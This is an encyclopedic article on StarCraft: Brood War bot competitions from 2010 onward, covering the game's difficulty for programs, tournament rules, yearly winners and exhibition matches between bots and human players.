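# StarCraft AI competitions and why solved sub-problems did not add up to human-level play

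## How StarCraft is played and how its bots compete

StarCraft: Brood War is a real-time strategy (RTS) game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998. Players gather resources, build bases and command armies all at the same time, without turns. In South Korea it became a televised professional sport with sponsored teams. Since 2010, researchers and hobbyists have entered bots, programs that play the game by themselves, in annual competitions. The two main academic competitions take place alongside the conferences Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment (AIIDE) and Computational Intelligence in Games (CIG), which later became the Conference on Games (CoG). In the main event at both, two bots play each other in a complete game under normal rules, with hidden information. The AIIDE series continues, and its *Call for StarCraft AI Competition* (2026) still names Brood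 War as the game to play.

The research programme behind these contests goes back to 2003, when Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, called for AI research on RTS games. *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*, by Buro and Furtak, makes the case more fully and gives three reasons why the computer opponents in commercial RTS games were poor by human standards. RTS games combine many objects, hidden information and speed, whereas the strongest game programs of the time played slow, turn-based games with everything in view. Publishers gave AI only about 15 per cent of processor time and memory, because graphics sold games. Programmers also had no contest to win, although rivalry among programmers had done a great deal to improve chess programs. Buro and Furtak wanted a system that could defeat human experts, and they thought there was a good chance of a strong one "within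 a couple of years". Buro's group wrote a free RTS engine and ran contests on it from 2006 to 2009. Attention then moved quickly to StarCraft because a new programming interface had opened that game to bots, according to *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* (Buro and Churchill, 2012).

### A match from first worker to defeat

Each player commands one of three races. The Terrans are humans with versatile units, such as the Marine, a cheap soldier with a gun. The Protoss, an alien civilisation, field fewer units, which are stronger and more expensive. Their early fighters are the Zealot, which attacks only at close range, and the Dragoon, which shoots from a distance. Late in a game they can build the Carrier, a huge flying ship that launches smaller craft. The insect-like Zerg rely on numbers. Their Zergling is cheap, fast and available within the first minutes, and their Mutalisk is a fast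 flyer that is more effective when the player controls it closely.

In a match between a Terran and a Zerg player, each player begins with one main building and a few workers beside a field of minerals. The workers gather minerals, which the player first spends on more workers to raise income. Churchill's university lecture *Intro to StarCraft* gives a beginner's plan for the Terran side: make workers until there are nine, build a supply depot (which raises the limit on how many units the player may own), continue to twelve workers, build two barracks, produce marines without pause, and attack with twelve of them. Serious players memorise such sequences, called build orders, much as chess players memorise openings.

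Meanwhile one worker leaves to scout. The fog of war hides whatever a player's own units cannot see, and on maps with three or four starting positions the player does not know where the enemy's base is. The player should adjust the plan to what the scout finds. If the Zerg player has hurried to build a spawning pool, the structure needed to produce Zerglings, a rush is coming, which is an attack in the first minutes that sacrifices economic growth. A Terran player who sees it in time can defend and end up with the stronger economy. If the Zerg player has instead built a second base near another mineral field, the added income will take a few minutes to make up for the investment, and the base will be weakly guarded until then. Churchill compares these choices to rock-paper-scissors, in which attacking early beats expanding, expanding beats defending, and defending beats attacking early.

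If neither side is defeated early, both expand, collect a second resource called Vespene gas, and construct buildings that unlock stronger units. Armies meet at choke points and on ramps, where height matters because units on low ground cannot see up. Players have to control individual units in a fight, pulling back damaged ones or concentrating fire, while also giving orders to their bases. Moment-to-moment control of units is called micromanagement, and decisions about economy, production, technology and expansion are called macromanagement. A player wins by destroying the opponent's structures, though people usually concede well before that. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* puts a typical game at about 25 minutes.

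### Why the game is hard for programs

Chess programs owe much of their strength to search, which means working through moves and replies many steps ahead. Search transfers badly to StarCraft because the game is so much larger, as Ontañón and colleagues estimated. On a map of 128 by 128 squares, 400 units can be arranged in 16,384^400 ways, or roughly 10^1685. Chess is usually said to have about 10^50 positions, and Go about 10^170. Ontañón and colleagues also assumed ten possible actions per unit and between 50 and 200 units, which gives a player 10^50 to 10^200 combined moves at any instant, compared with about 35 in chess. A 25-minute game at 24 frames (updates of the game) per second has 36,000 such instants, while a chess game has about 80.

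This estimate is loose. Four hundred units is a very full map, the count allows all of them to share a square, and most of the arrangements make no difference to who is winning. Even so, the number is too large for any program to list its options and compare them, so every bot must first simplify the game. The estimate is a much weaker guide to how hard the game is to play well, because people play it well without enumerating anything.

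Other difficulties are unrelated to size. Both players act at once, so a bot cannot analyse a settled position or prepare for a single reply. The game advances every 42 milliseconds whether or not a player has decided what to do, and orders take time to carry out. *StarCraft AI Competition* (Farooq, Oh and colleagues, 2016) notes that StarCraft has no simulator in which a bot could look ahead by trying out a plan before committing to it.

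Because of the fog, a bot has to act on old and partial information. A scout may have seen two barracks three minutes ago, but there may be five now. Even if the bot knew about all of the opponent's buildings, it would not know how the opponent intends to use them.

Decisions can also take minutes to show their effects. Building a second base weakens a player's army at first and strengthens it minutes later, and a player may lose at minute twenty because of a choice made at minute four. *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, describes a match in which a person ran a single Zergling past a bot's army, and the army chased it all over the map. The pursuit may have looked correct at each moment, since an army beats one Zergling, but it gave the person time to build the force for the final attack.

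### What a bot receives and what it can order

Bots play Brood War through the Brood War Application Programming Interface (BWAPI), a free, unofficial library first developed in 2009, because Blizzard did not design the game for programs to play. BWAPI's own documentation calls it a third-party "hack" that breaks the game's licence terms. The library loads itself into the running game, reads the game's memory, and calls the bot's code on every frame and at events such as the start of the game or a unit's death. The bot can then look up each accessible unit's type, exact position, health and shields, and issue orders such as move, attack, patrol, build or stop.

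Bots are still subject to the fog of war. Under the default settings, a bot can access all visible units and no others, according to BWAPI. When an enemy unit moves back into the fog, the bot loses access to it, so the bot's author must write code to store what the bot has seen. A setting called complete map information removes the fog, but competition rules forbid it, and a referee program can lock the default settings.

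A human player sees one part of the map at a time and gives every order with a mouse and keyboard. According to Churchill, professionals perform 300 to 500 actions a minute, or five to eight a second. A bot gets exact figures for everything visible anywhere on the map, 24 times a second, and can give orders to all of its units each time. Buro and Furtak had built the same freedom into their own engine, so that a program fighting two battles would never need to switch its view between them. This gives bots a large advantage in speed and precision in any match against people.

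In other respects the bot is at a disadvantage. A person can send a worker to mine with a click and hardly any thought, but the bot's author has to write code that finds an idle worker, measures its distance to every mineral patch, picks the nearest and gives the order. The author also has to write code to recognize that a base has a narrow entrance, which a person notices easily.

### The usual sub-problems

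Since nobody can search the whole game, nearly all authors divide it into sub-problems and write a separate piece of code, a module, for each. Ontañón and colleagues list the common sub-problems as strategy, tactics, control of single units, terrain analysis and intelligence gathering. The list below also includes the parts that authors often split off from these.

- Strategy: which army, technology and general plan to pursue against this opponent.
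- Build order: the sequence in which to make the buildings, units and upgrades that the plan needs.
- Resource management: how to assign workers, and how to divide income between growth, technology and army.
- Building placement: where to put each structure so that it shields the base and does not trap the player's own units.
- Terrain analysis: where the map has choke points, high ground, islands and sites for new bases.
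- Scouting: when to send units to look, and what to infer from the little they see.
- Opponent modelling: what the other player is likely to do next.
- Tactics: where and when groups of units should attack, hold or retreat.
- Micromanagement: how each unit should move, fire and flee during a fight.
- Pathfinding: how to get units from one place to another quickly and safely.

The parts run at different speeds. The survey estimates that a player changes strategy about every three minutes, tactics about every thirty seconds, and the behaviour of a single unit about every second. The parts also depend on one another. Strategy determines which units the tactics module can use, and what one unit sees in a skirmish can be a reason to drop the strategy. Ontañón and colleagues consider it a significant challenge in its own right to make the modules communicate, settle their conflicts and share resources.

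### A competition game, step by step

Details of the format have varied, but CILab's *2023 Rules* (2023) are typical. CILab, a South Korean university laboratory, wrote them for the CoG contest and based them on the AIIDE rules.

Authors submit their bot with its source code. The organisers check that the code matches the program that will play, and publish everything afterwards. The StarCraft AI Competition's *Revised Rules*, written for AIIDE in 2011, explain that publication is meant to let newcomers build on earlier entries. The maps come from human play; the 2023 organisers chose nine, taking into account a professional league and the online rankings. Organisers sometimes enter their own bots, so the maps are drawn in a way that no single party can control. Each entrant supplies a number, and the numbers together seed the random choice.

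A central server then picks two free machines, sends them the bots and the map, and starts the game. The software removes the delay between frames, so matches run much faster than a person could follow. The rules limit computing time. A bot should finish its work on each frame within 42 milliseconds, and it loses immediately if one frame takes longer than 10 seconds, ten frames take longer than 1 second, or 320 frames take longer than 55 milliseconds. A bot that crashes the game also loses. If a match is still undecided after 85,714 frames, equivalent to an hour of play, the side with the higher in-game score wins. Some results therefore reflect sound programming more than good play, because a bot with a better strategy still loses if a memory fault crashes the game.

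Bots can carry information from one game to the next. Each has a folder it can read and a folder it can write to, both empty when the tournament begins. During a game, a bot can record, for example, which opening it used and whether it won. The server moves these notes to the readable folder only at the end of a round, when every bot has met every other bot on the current map. A bot therefore plays the first round with no knowledge of its opponents, and each later round with the records of the previous rounds. It can use these records for strategy selection, which means choosing a prepared plan before a game based on the results of earlier games against the same opponent. In announcing the 2014 AIIDE contest, Buro presented such memory as a way to replicate the conditions of professional play.

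The tournament is a round robin, in which every bot plays every other equally often. *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results* (Churchill and Kelly, 2019) reports 100 games for each pair of bots, ten on each map, and about 1,300 games per bot. The final ranking is by win rate, the share of its games that a bot won. With so many games, luck has little effect, but the win rate measures a bot's results only against that year's field. A bot that wins every game against the weaker half of the field and 60 per cent against the stronger half finishes with a win rate of about 80 per cent, and the same bot would score lower against better opponents.

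### Levels of human play

Comparing bots with people requires a different scale, such as that of the online ladder iCCup, which grades players from E up to A+ and then Olympic. In their 2013 survey, Ontañón and colleagues placed average amateurs between C+ and B and professionals between A− and A+. The best bots of the time ranked between D and D+.

"Amateur" covers a wide range of skill. For a 2017 exhibition, the CIG organisers chose a professional and two players who did not play for a living, a novice with a ladder rating of about 1100 and a middle-level player rated about 1500. "Expert" is an even looser term, usually meaning a very strong player who is not, or is no longer, a Brood War professional. Farooq and colleagues apply it to their co-author In-Suk Oh, a former professional at the sequel, StarCraft II. Professionals are the players who compete in the leagues, and people generally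 have them in mind when they ask whether a machine has mastered a game.

The term "human-level" has no clear meaning without specifying one of these groups. Čertický and colleagues judged the strongest bots of 2017 to be at "an amateur human level", while according to the home page of the StarCraft AI Competition (2024), the best human players were still better than the bots. These statements are compatible because amateurs rank below professionals. On the iCCup scale of 2013, all average amateurs ranked between the best bot and the weakest professional.

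## The AIIDE and CIG competitions from 2010 to 2026

Bots had been competing in tournaments for three years when the 2013 survey ranked the best of them below the average amateur. Ben Weber of the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran the first tournament at the 2010 AIIDE conference. He later wrote in Game Developer, a games industry website, that most AI researchers had been unable to apply their work to RTS games as complex as those then on sale.

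### Four categories in 2010

Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* describes the four contests in Weber's event. The first was a battle between ready-made armies on flat ground, repeated with four different line-ups of units. The second was also purely a battle, but on more complex terrain. The third was a reduced game of StarCraft, in which every bot played Protoss on one known map, without late-game units or fog of war. The fourth was the full game.

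FreSCBot won both combat contests, the first against five rivals and the second against one. MimicBot won the reduced game, which had eight entrants, by copying its opponent's build order and taking an economic advantage whenever it could. That plan relied on the absence of fog of war, which let MimicBot see what its opponent was building. Overmind, a Zerg bot from the University of California, Berkeley, won the full game. It defended early on and then wore its opponents down with Mutalisks. A defensive Terran bot, krasi0, came second and lost only to Overmind. Chronos came third, according to Churchill, Preuss and colleagues in *StarCraft Bots and Competitions*.

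The organisers ran every game by hand on two laptops and wrote down the results. Because they could run so few games, they used a knockout format in which randomly paired bots played best-of-five matches and were eliminated after losing two matches. UAlbertaBot, which Churchill, Buro and a group of students at the University of Alberta had begun that summer, was eliminated early. Churchill considers its combat and micromanagement well implemented, and blames the defeat on several serious bugs in its early game and build-order planning. The team then rewrote the bot from scratch.

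The CIG conference tried to hold its own contest in the same year. Johan Hagelbäck, Mike Preuss and Weber planned a reduced game like the third AIIDE category, with Terrans in place of Protoss. They wanted to use new maps that a program had evolved and hardly anyone had tested. The maps crashed many of the bots, and the terrain analysis library that most of them used, so often that the organisers felt unable to name a winner.

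### New rules at AIIDE in 2011 and 2012

The University of Alberta took over the AIIDE competition in 2011, with Buro and Churchill as organisers. They kept only the full game because too few bots had entered the other three categories. From then on, neither AIIDE nor CIG scored combat or any other sub-problem separately, so a good module could improve a bot's results only by helping it win full games.

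They also automated the tournament. New software started games on 20 computers at once and collected the results, so 13 bots could play 2,340 games in five days. That was enough for a round robin, so the ranking no longer depended on lucky pairings. Churchill (2011) explained in *Cumulative Tournament Results*, a message to the entrants during the event, that the first version of the software had been recording some bots as crashed, and therefore beaten, when they were only waiting for an opponent that had dropped out. The opponent's record showed that it had never got past the first frame, so Churchill could work out the correct result.

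The third change required entrants to submit their source code and let the organisers publish it. This helped newcomers and guarded against cheating, since anyone could read the programs and nobody could watch thousands of games. Churchill also hoped that entrants would borrow from one another, so that each year's bots would be at least as strong as the last year's. The Overmind team stayed away in 2011 because it did not want to publish its code and because rushes beat its bot easily.

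Bot authors borrowed code from one another. ICEBot, which won in 2014, started from the code of an earlier Protoss bot, AIUR, and LetaBot, third in the same year, started from UAlbertaBot. The 2019 winner, Locutus, is a modified version of Steamhammer, which itself descends from UAlbertaBot, according to Steamhammer's home page, *Steamhammer* (Scott, 2026). Locutus's author later released a stronger bot, and its project page, *Stardust*, forbids others to enter modified versions without permission, because barely altered copies of Locutus had flooded the 2018 tournaments. More entrants therefore did not always bring more distinct ideas.

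In 2012 the organisers introduced the folders for notes on earlier games. They released the notes only after each full round so that the schedule would not favour some bots. Six of the ten entrants used the folders, including the top four. UAlbertaBot had three openings that year and chose among them with a standard formula called UCB-1, which favours options that have done well but also gives weight to those with little data. The bot's win rate rose from 60 per cent at the beginning to 68.6 per cent at the end.

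Despite this rise, learning lowered the bot's final placing, by Churchill's own account. Two of its three openings were poorly implemented, and it spent many games trying them before it settled on the third, a Zealot rush. If it had rushed in every game, it would have finished second instead of third. Strategy selection is limited by the quality of the strategies available to it.

### Secret maps and changing rules at CIG

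CIG held its first successful contest in 2011, under Preuss and Tobias Mahlmann of the IT University of Copenhagen. They used the full game and established maps from league play. AIIDE published its ten maps well in advance and kept the same ones from 2011 to 2015, whereas CIG kept its maps secret. Both events took place in August and attracted many of the same bots, and the CIG organisers hoped that unknown maps would produce different results.

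Churchill and colleagues conclude that the best bots depended little on knowing the maps beforehand. Skynet won both AIIDE and CIG in 2012, and UAlbertaBot and AIUR took the next two places in both, in opposite order. This holds only for the top finishers. Many bots crashed on any map that was not 128 by 128 squares, and two of them, Xelnaga and BroodwarBotQ, did worse on maps with six possible starting positions, where the enemy is harder to find. UAlbertaBot did better on those maps, probably because it scouted efficiently.

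The CIG competition had technical problems for several years. In 2011 the organisers had no tournament software and ran the games by hand, first in two groups of five bots and then in a final group of four. In 2012 they borrowed the AIIDE software, but a bot could not read files it had saved on one of the six computers when it played on another. Bots also crashed more than three times as often as at AIIDE. In 2013 the organisers had to disable file saving altogether, and it first worked fully at CIG in 2014.

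By then a group at Sejong University in South Korea, led by Kyung-Joong Kim, had taken charge of the CIG competition. The 2014 competition used 20 unknown maps, more than any StarCraft AI competition before it. CIG did not require entrants to publish their source code in 2011. An open-source requirement was in force by 2015, when the organisers dropped it, hoping to attract authors who wanted to keep their code private. The 2023 rules provide for publication again. The 2015 rules also allowed one author to enter several bots, and some entrants objected that one of these bots could lose to another on purpose or pass it information. The organisers found no sign of either.

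### Skynet, UAlbertaBot and AIUR, 2011 to 2013

Three Protoss bots took the first three places at AIIDE in each of these years. Skynet, by Andrew Smith, a British software engineer, held off early attacks with well-controlled Dragoons while building a sound economy. The rewritten UAlbertaBot attacked early with Zealots. AIUR, by Florian Richoux, a graduate student at the University of Nantes, picked one of several "moods" at the start of each game, such as rush, defence or fast expansion. The mood influenced its build order and when it attacked.

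Skynet won in 2011 with 88.9 per cent of its games, but it lost 19 of 30 to AIUR. AIUR lost 29 of 30 to UAlbertaBot, which lost 26 of 30 to Skynet. Xelnaga was a version of AIUR modified to attack early with Dark Templars, Protoss units that most others cannot see. In 2012 it won about 70 per cent of its games against Skynet on CIG's three-player maps, but it lost consistently to AIUR and finished sixth.

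The whole field's improvement in this period is harder to measure. Churchill and colleagues use BTHAI, a bot that hardly changed between the CIG contests of 2011 and 2012, as a benchmark. It won more than half of its qualifying games in 2011 but only about 20 per cent of its games in 2012, when it came last. Part of this fall is due to the draw, because BTHAI was in the group without Skynet, UAlbertaBot and AIUR in 2011 but had to play all three in 2012.

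In 2013 UAlbertaBot won AIIDE, winning 84.49 per cent of its games. It now attacked with its first combat unit and used a combat simulator to decide when to retreat. At CIG a few weeks earlier it had finished well behind Skynet, and Churchill and colleagues presume that the disabled learning files put it at a disadvantage. A simpler explanation is that, according to Churchill's chronology, the new version was not ready in time and the team sent the previous year's bot to CIG. Comparing the two results therefore gives only weak evidence of how much learning helped.

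The 2013 event was the smallest, with eight bots. Ximp, by Tomáš Vajda, expanded early behind a wall of defensive cannons and won late in the game with Carriers. It crashed in every game on one of the ten maps and finished fourth, winning 56.57 per cent of its games. Without the crashes it would probably have passed AIUR, which finished third with 58.51 per cent, but it would have stayed behind Skynet even if it had won every game on that map.

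### New winners from 2014

After the low turnout of 2013, the AIIDE organisers advertised more widely and began automatically re-entering a team's bot from the previous year if the team sent nothing new, so they could see how much the new bots had improved. UAlbertaBot and Skynet, first and second in 2013, returned unchanged and finished seventh and fifth. ICEBot, which opened with a bunker defence and attacked once certain conditions held, came first. Ximp, with its crashes fixed, came second, and LetaBot, whose early bunker attack ended many games quickly, came third. The same three bots led at CIG. The fall of UAlbertaBot and Skynet is better evidence of progress than BTHAI's decline, because both programs were unchanged and faced their successors directly.

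The leaders changed again in 2015, when Zerg bots took the top three places in both series. Zerg bots had been rare until then, and none entered CIG in 2012. Tscmoo, which had almost a dozen strategies and learned which to use against each opponent, won AIIDE with 88.52 per cent. ZZZKBot came second with 87.84 per cent and won CIG. It used the same strategy in every game, a Zergling rush at the earliest possible moment, and did about as well as Tscmoo because most of the other bots could not defend against it.

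UAlbertaBot returned in 2015 as the first entrant to play Random, meaning that the game assigns its race after the start and the opponent has to scout to find out which. It won more than half of its games against every other bot but finished fourth, because bots were ranked by overall win rate, and a win over a weak bot counted as much as a win over a strong one. One of its three races failed against some weak opponents, so it beat them only about two-thirds of the time, while the bots ranked above it won nearly all such games.

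The AIIDE tournament also moved to virtual machines in 2015. It had previously run on 20 Windows XP machines in a student computer lab, which were free only between terms. Nicolas Barriga, a doctoral student of Buro's, moved it to 12 virtual machines on four servers. The games could now run for two weeks, and the organisers could stop and restart them from home. The number of games doubled to 20,788. Each pair of bots played 90 games, but the differences between first and second and between third and fourth were less than one percentage point, and Churchill treats both as ties.

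### Company teams in 2017 and 2018

The 2017 AIIDE event was the largest, with 28 bots and 110 games for each pair. Facebook entered a bot that lost to hobbyists' bots, according to Firstpost's *Facebook's first AI bot for 'StarCraft*. The organisers' slides, *AIIDE2017 StarcraftAICompetition*, show that the top ten formed a complete circle. The winner beat the second-placed bot, which beat the tenth, which beat the sixth, and so on until the seventh beat the winner.

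A year later the entrants included Facebook AI Research with CherryPi, the South Korean company Samsung SDS with SAIDA, and the Chinese video platform Bilibili with LastOrder. SAIDA won and CherryPi came second. MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout* noted the winner's traditional design, at a time when the AI company DeepMind was applying machine learning to StarCraft II. DeepMind and Facebook both helped fund the competition.

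Samsung and Facebook entered no new bots in 2019 and withdrew their existing ones, which would otherwise have returned automatically. LastOrder was also withdrawn. Hobbyists lost interest too, or at least ran out of time. Churchill and Kelly list 21 new registrations for 2019, of which nine never led to a submission and one ended in a withdrawal. The field also included three older bots.

### The student tournament

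A third series, the Student StarCraft AI Tournament (SSCAIT), ran alongside the two academic ones. Michal Čertický founded it in 2011 for an introductory AI course at Comenius University in Bratislava, and all 50 of its first participants were students there. The next year it opened to entrants worldwide, with separate prizes for students who wrote their bots alone.

SSCAIT was most useful to bot authors as a place to test. For about eleven months of the year, bots played each other continuously while their authors uploaded new versions, and the tournament itself took up to three weeks at the end. The organisers ran one game at a time, about 150 a day, and streamed them all live. They later adopted the AIIDE software so that the same bot could enter all three series. SSCAIT drew more entrants than the other two, with a peak of 78 in 2017, but ran far fewer games. Jay Scott, who wrote the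 bot Steamhammer and keeps a *tournament history* of it, regards AIIDE's ranking as the most accurate.

### From 2019 to 2026

The AIIDE field stayed small after the companies left, with nine to thirteen bots each year from 2020 to 2025 by Scott's count. Two bots usually finished well ahead of the rest. In 2019 Locutus came first with a win rate of 90.24 per cent, followed by Dan Gant's PurpleWave with 88.89 per cent, while the third-placed bot had 69.39 per cent. In 2021 Stardust won 95.63 per cent of its games and BananaBrain 79.7 per cent, while the next bot won barely half.

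BananaBrain, a Protoss bot by Johan de Jong, then overtook Stardust. It ranked first in 2022 (Scott, *AIIDE 2022 what Steamhammer learned*) and won again in 2023 with 84.54 per cent to Stardust's 83.43. Stardust won slightly more of their direct games that year (Scott, *AIIDE 2023*, 2023), but BananaBrain did better against the other seven bots. UAlbertaBot, now playing Random, came eighth out of nine in 2023, ten years after its victory.

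The next two years are less well documented. The StarCraft AI Competition's home page confirms that the 2024 event took place. It had ten entrants, and PurpleWave came second. Scott lists eleven entrants for October 2025, with Steamhammer in sixth place.

AIIDE issued a call for entries for 2026, with the games scheduled before the conference. At least one entry was finished: Scott released Steamhammer 6.2.4 for the event on 15 October 2026. Without published results, however, it remains unconfirmed that the tournament took place. Scott also notes that the Steamhammer version that plays Random had lost ground on BASIL, an online ladder for bots, although its play had improved. Its rivals had become stronger within a few months, and Scott suspects that their developers were using AI to write code.

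The CIG series continued after the conference changed its name in 2019, and Kim, now at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, remained an organiser. Bae's results page on the contest site, *IEEE CoG StarCraft AI Competition 2023*, links to results for every year from 2015 to 2022, and the latest edition it lists is 2023. PurpleWave won the first contest under the new name and came second in 2023.

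### Entrants, games and winners by year

Most of the entrant and game totals up to 2019 come from Churchill and Kelly, and the later AIIDE entrant counts come from Scott. Dashes mark missing entries.

**AIIDE**

| Year | Entrants | Games | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (full game) | 17 to 28 | 70 | Overmind | krasi0 | Chronos |
| 2011 | 13 | 2,340 | Skynet | UAlbertaBot | AIUR |
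| 2012 | 10 | 8,279 | Skynet | AIUR | UAlbertaBot |
| 2013 | 8 | 5,597 | UAlbertaBot | Skynet | AIUR |
| 2014 | 18 | 10,251 | ICEBot | Ximp | LetaBot |
| 2015 | 22 | 20,788 | tscmoo | ZZZKBot | Overkill |
| 2016 | 21 | 18,882 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 28 | 41,580 | – | PurpleWave | – |
| 2018 | 27 | 34,694 | SAIDA | CherryPi | – |
| 2019 | 14 | 9,090 | Locutus | PurpleWave | DaQin |
| 2020 | 13 | – | – | – | – |
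| 2021 | 10 | 6,737 | Stardust | BananaBrain | Dragon |
| 2022 | 11 | – | BananaBrain | Stardust | – |
| 2023 | 9 | about 10,440 | BananaBrain | Stardust | PurpleWave |
| 2024 | 10 | – | – | PurpleWave | – |
| 2025 | 11 | – | – | – | – |

**CIG, from 2019 CoG**

| Year | Entrants | Games | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | – | – | no winner | no winner | no winner |
| 2011 | 10 | 260 | Skynet | UAlbertaBot | Xelnaga |
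| 2012 | 10 | 4,050 | Skynet | UAlbertaBot | AIUR |
| 2013 | 8 | 896 | Skynet | UAlbertaBot | AIUR |
| 2014 | 13 | 4,680 | ICEBot | Ximp | LetaBot |
| 2015 | 14 | 2,730 | ZZZKBot | tscmoo | Overkill |
| 2016 | 18 | 14,787 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 20 | 23,750 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 27 | 43,875 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 27 | 14,027 | PurpleWave | – | Locutus |
| 2020 to 2022 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | – | – | – | PurpleWave | – |

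Sources disagree on several of these counts, especially those for 2010. The Escapist's *StarCraft AI Competition Yields Some Awesome Results*, a news report from the week of the event, gives 28 bots. Churchill's history gives 26 entrants across the four categories. Churchill and Kelly give 17 without saying what they counted, but their other figures concern the full game, so 17 may be the number of bots in the full-game category alone. Their total of 70 games is hard to reconcile with this reading. Eliminating 16 of 17 bots after two defeats each takes at least 32 matches, and a best-of-five match lasts at least three games, so the minimum would be 96 games. Either some matches were shorter or the record is incomplete.

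Arithmetic settles some of the other disagreements. Churchill and Kelly give 40 games for CIG 2011, but that is the number each bot played in the first stage, and the format implies 260 in all. For CIG 2013 the published totals are 896, about 1,000 and 2,500. Only 896 matches the reported 32 rounds among eight bots. For AIIDE 2015 Churchill and colleagues mention 23 bots, but the official report by the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2015) gives 22. The lower count fits better, because 90 rounds among 22 bots come to 20,790 games, two more than the organisers recorded. The total for 2023 is an estimate from the 290 rounds that Scott reports in *AIIDE 2023 map tables by bot*.

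Scott counts 25 bots in 2018 and 13 in 2019, slightly fewer than the organisers do in both years. The 2019 difference probably comes from Stormbreaker, which the organisers disqualified, since 9,090 games is almost exactly what 14 bots would play at 100 games a pair.

The 2026 call describes that year's competition as the eighteenth, which also appears to be wrong. The annual event began in 2010, and entrant records exist for every year from then until 2025, so the 2026 event would be the seventeenth. This count matches the official reports, which list the 2013 competition as the fourth and the 2015 competition as the sixth.

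## How the bots fared against human players

Evidence of how well the bots played against people comes from a few exhibition matches, some informal testing and one experiment. The table lists the matches on record between leading Brood War bots and people of known skill level. A dash means the published accounts do not give the number of games.

| Year | Person | Level | Opponents | Games | Result |
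|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | =DoGo= | Expert, played in the World Cyber Games of 2001 | Top AIIDE bots | – | =DoGo= won |
| 2010 | Ben Weber | Strong amateur | Overmind | 3 | Weber won all |
| 2010 | Oriol Vinyals | Expert, once among Europe's top 16 | Overmind, in practice | – | Vinyals eventually lost |
| 2012 | Bakuryu | A− on iCCup | Skynet | – | Bakuryu won |
| 2015 | In-Suk Oh | Former StarCraft II professional | Most of the CIG field | – | Oh beat the top three |
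| 2015 | Djem5 | One of the best Protoss players outside Korea | tscmoo, ZZZKBot, UAlbertaBot | 7 | Djem5 won all |
| 2017 | Byung-Gu Song | Professional | ZZZKBot, tscmoo, MJBOT | 3 | Song won all |
| 2017 | Unnamed | Middle level, rated about 1500 | The same three | 3 | Bots won all |
| 2017 | Unnamed | Novice, rated about 1100 | The same three | 3 | Bots won two |

### Single fights and full games in 2010

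After the first AIIDE tournament, Weber played the winners of all four categories. EIS Blog's *Man vs Bot*, a post on his research group's site, gives the results of 17 games. In combat on flat ground, FreSCBot beat him with each of three types of unit. On uneven ground, he used the terrain to win all three fights against the same bot. He then beat MimicBot 2–1 in the reduced game and Overmind 3–0 in the full game, although he said he was nowhere near professional level. In one of the games against Overmind, the bot scouted early but still built its spawning pool too late to defend against his Zealots. Weber did better as the categories came closer to the full game, though 17 games by one person are weak evidence.

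The expert in the official exhibition, =DoGo=, also beat the top bots, according to EIS Blog's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010).

Vinyals is the main counter-example. He was a doctoral student at Berkeley and the Overmind team's practice opponent. Ars Technica's *Skynet meets the Swarm* describes him as a former number one in Spain, and Engadget's *Berkeley Overmind AI wins the 2010 StarCraft AI competition* reports that the bot eventually beat him. So an expert could lose a game to a bot in 2010, but without a count of games there is little evidence of how often. Weber wrote in Game Developer that testing with a former professional had shown Overmind to be below expert level, though it could defeat most casual players.

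### The Zergling chase

Bakuryu, who played against Skynet in 2012, had an iCCup rank at the lower end of the professional range. Churchill (2013) gives no score in *2013 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition Report* but takes the match as proof that bots were still very weak against people. Bakuryu noticed that Skynet's units chased any Zergling that came near them, so he ran Zerglings around Skynet's base to keep its army busy while he built flying units to attack with. Čertický and colleagues later described the same chase, but with a single Zergling.

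Suppose a bot compares the two forces whenever an enemy comes near, and attacks if it predicts a win. When a single Zergling approaches the bot's army, the bot chooses to attack. A second later the Zergling has moved on, so the bot repeats the comparison and chooses to attack again. The bot is right each time that it would win the fight, but the fight never happens because the Zergling keeps running.

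The comparison also leaves out what else the army could be doing. While the army chases, it is not attacking the opponent's new base or guarding its own workers. One second of this does almost no harm, but several minutes give the opponent time to build an air force in safety. To recognise the harm, the bot would have to estimate what the opponent is producing under the fog and how that production will affect the game later. According to Churchill, the consequences come five minutes or more later. He thought the ability to detect when an opponent was exploiting their behaviour would help bots most against people.

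UAlbertaBot's Zealots or workers would chase an enemy scout around their own base, which delayed the bot's rush and almost always lost it the game. Churchill's team fixed this by letting only one worker chase a scout. A rule like that stops one known trick, but a human opponent can look for another.

Bakuryu also used the layout of his base to beat Skynet's Zealots. The Zealots would normally have destroyed his three sunken colonies, which are stationary Zerg defences. But he had arranged his buildings as a maze, and most of the Zealots died before they could attack the colonies. A bot that only compared the total strength of the two sides would have misjudged this fight, because the outcome depended on the route the Zealots had to take.

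### The 2015 matches

Djem5 played three of the top four bots from AIIDE 2015. The match against tscmoo was best-of-five, and the other two were best-of-three. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition published an explanation of every game.

In the first game, tscmoo put its defences at its second base. Djem5's Zealots ran past them into the main base and killed the workers. According to the report, most bots would have stopped to attack the defences because they were the nearest target.

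The third game was closer. Tscmoo held three bases and a large force of Hydralisks, which are ranged Zerg ground units. Its combat simulation predicted that they would lose to Djem5's Zealots, so they retreated. Avoiding a losing fight was sensible, but the Hydralisks scattered across the map, which left the army much weaker than it would have been in one place, and Djem5 destroyed the third base. The same simulation had worked well in most situations during the tournament.

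Against UAlbertaBot, which also relied on a combat simulation, Djem5 placed Dragoons behind a row of Zealots. The bot's units tried to reach the Dragoons but could not get through, and they wandered because the game's built-in pathfinding ignores moving units. In their second game, the simulation omitted an upgrade that extends the Dragoons' range, so the bot's Marines repeatedly walked into fire.

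ZZZKBot rushed in both of its games. Djem5 scouted the first rush early, stopped it with defensive cannons and then destroyed the bot's base. The second game went the same way. Farooq and colleagues report similar results from Oh's games against the CIG entrants that year. ZZZKBot's rush had won 81 per cent of its games against other bots at CIG, but Oh held it easily, and the bot had no way to recover. Oh also saw from tscmoo's buildings that it was preparing flying units and made the right counter, but the bot carried on with its plan.

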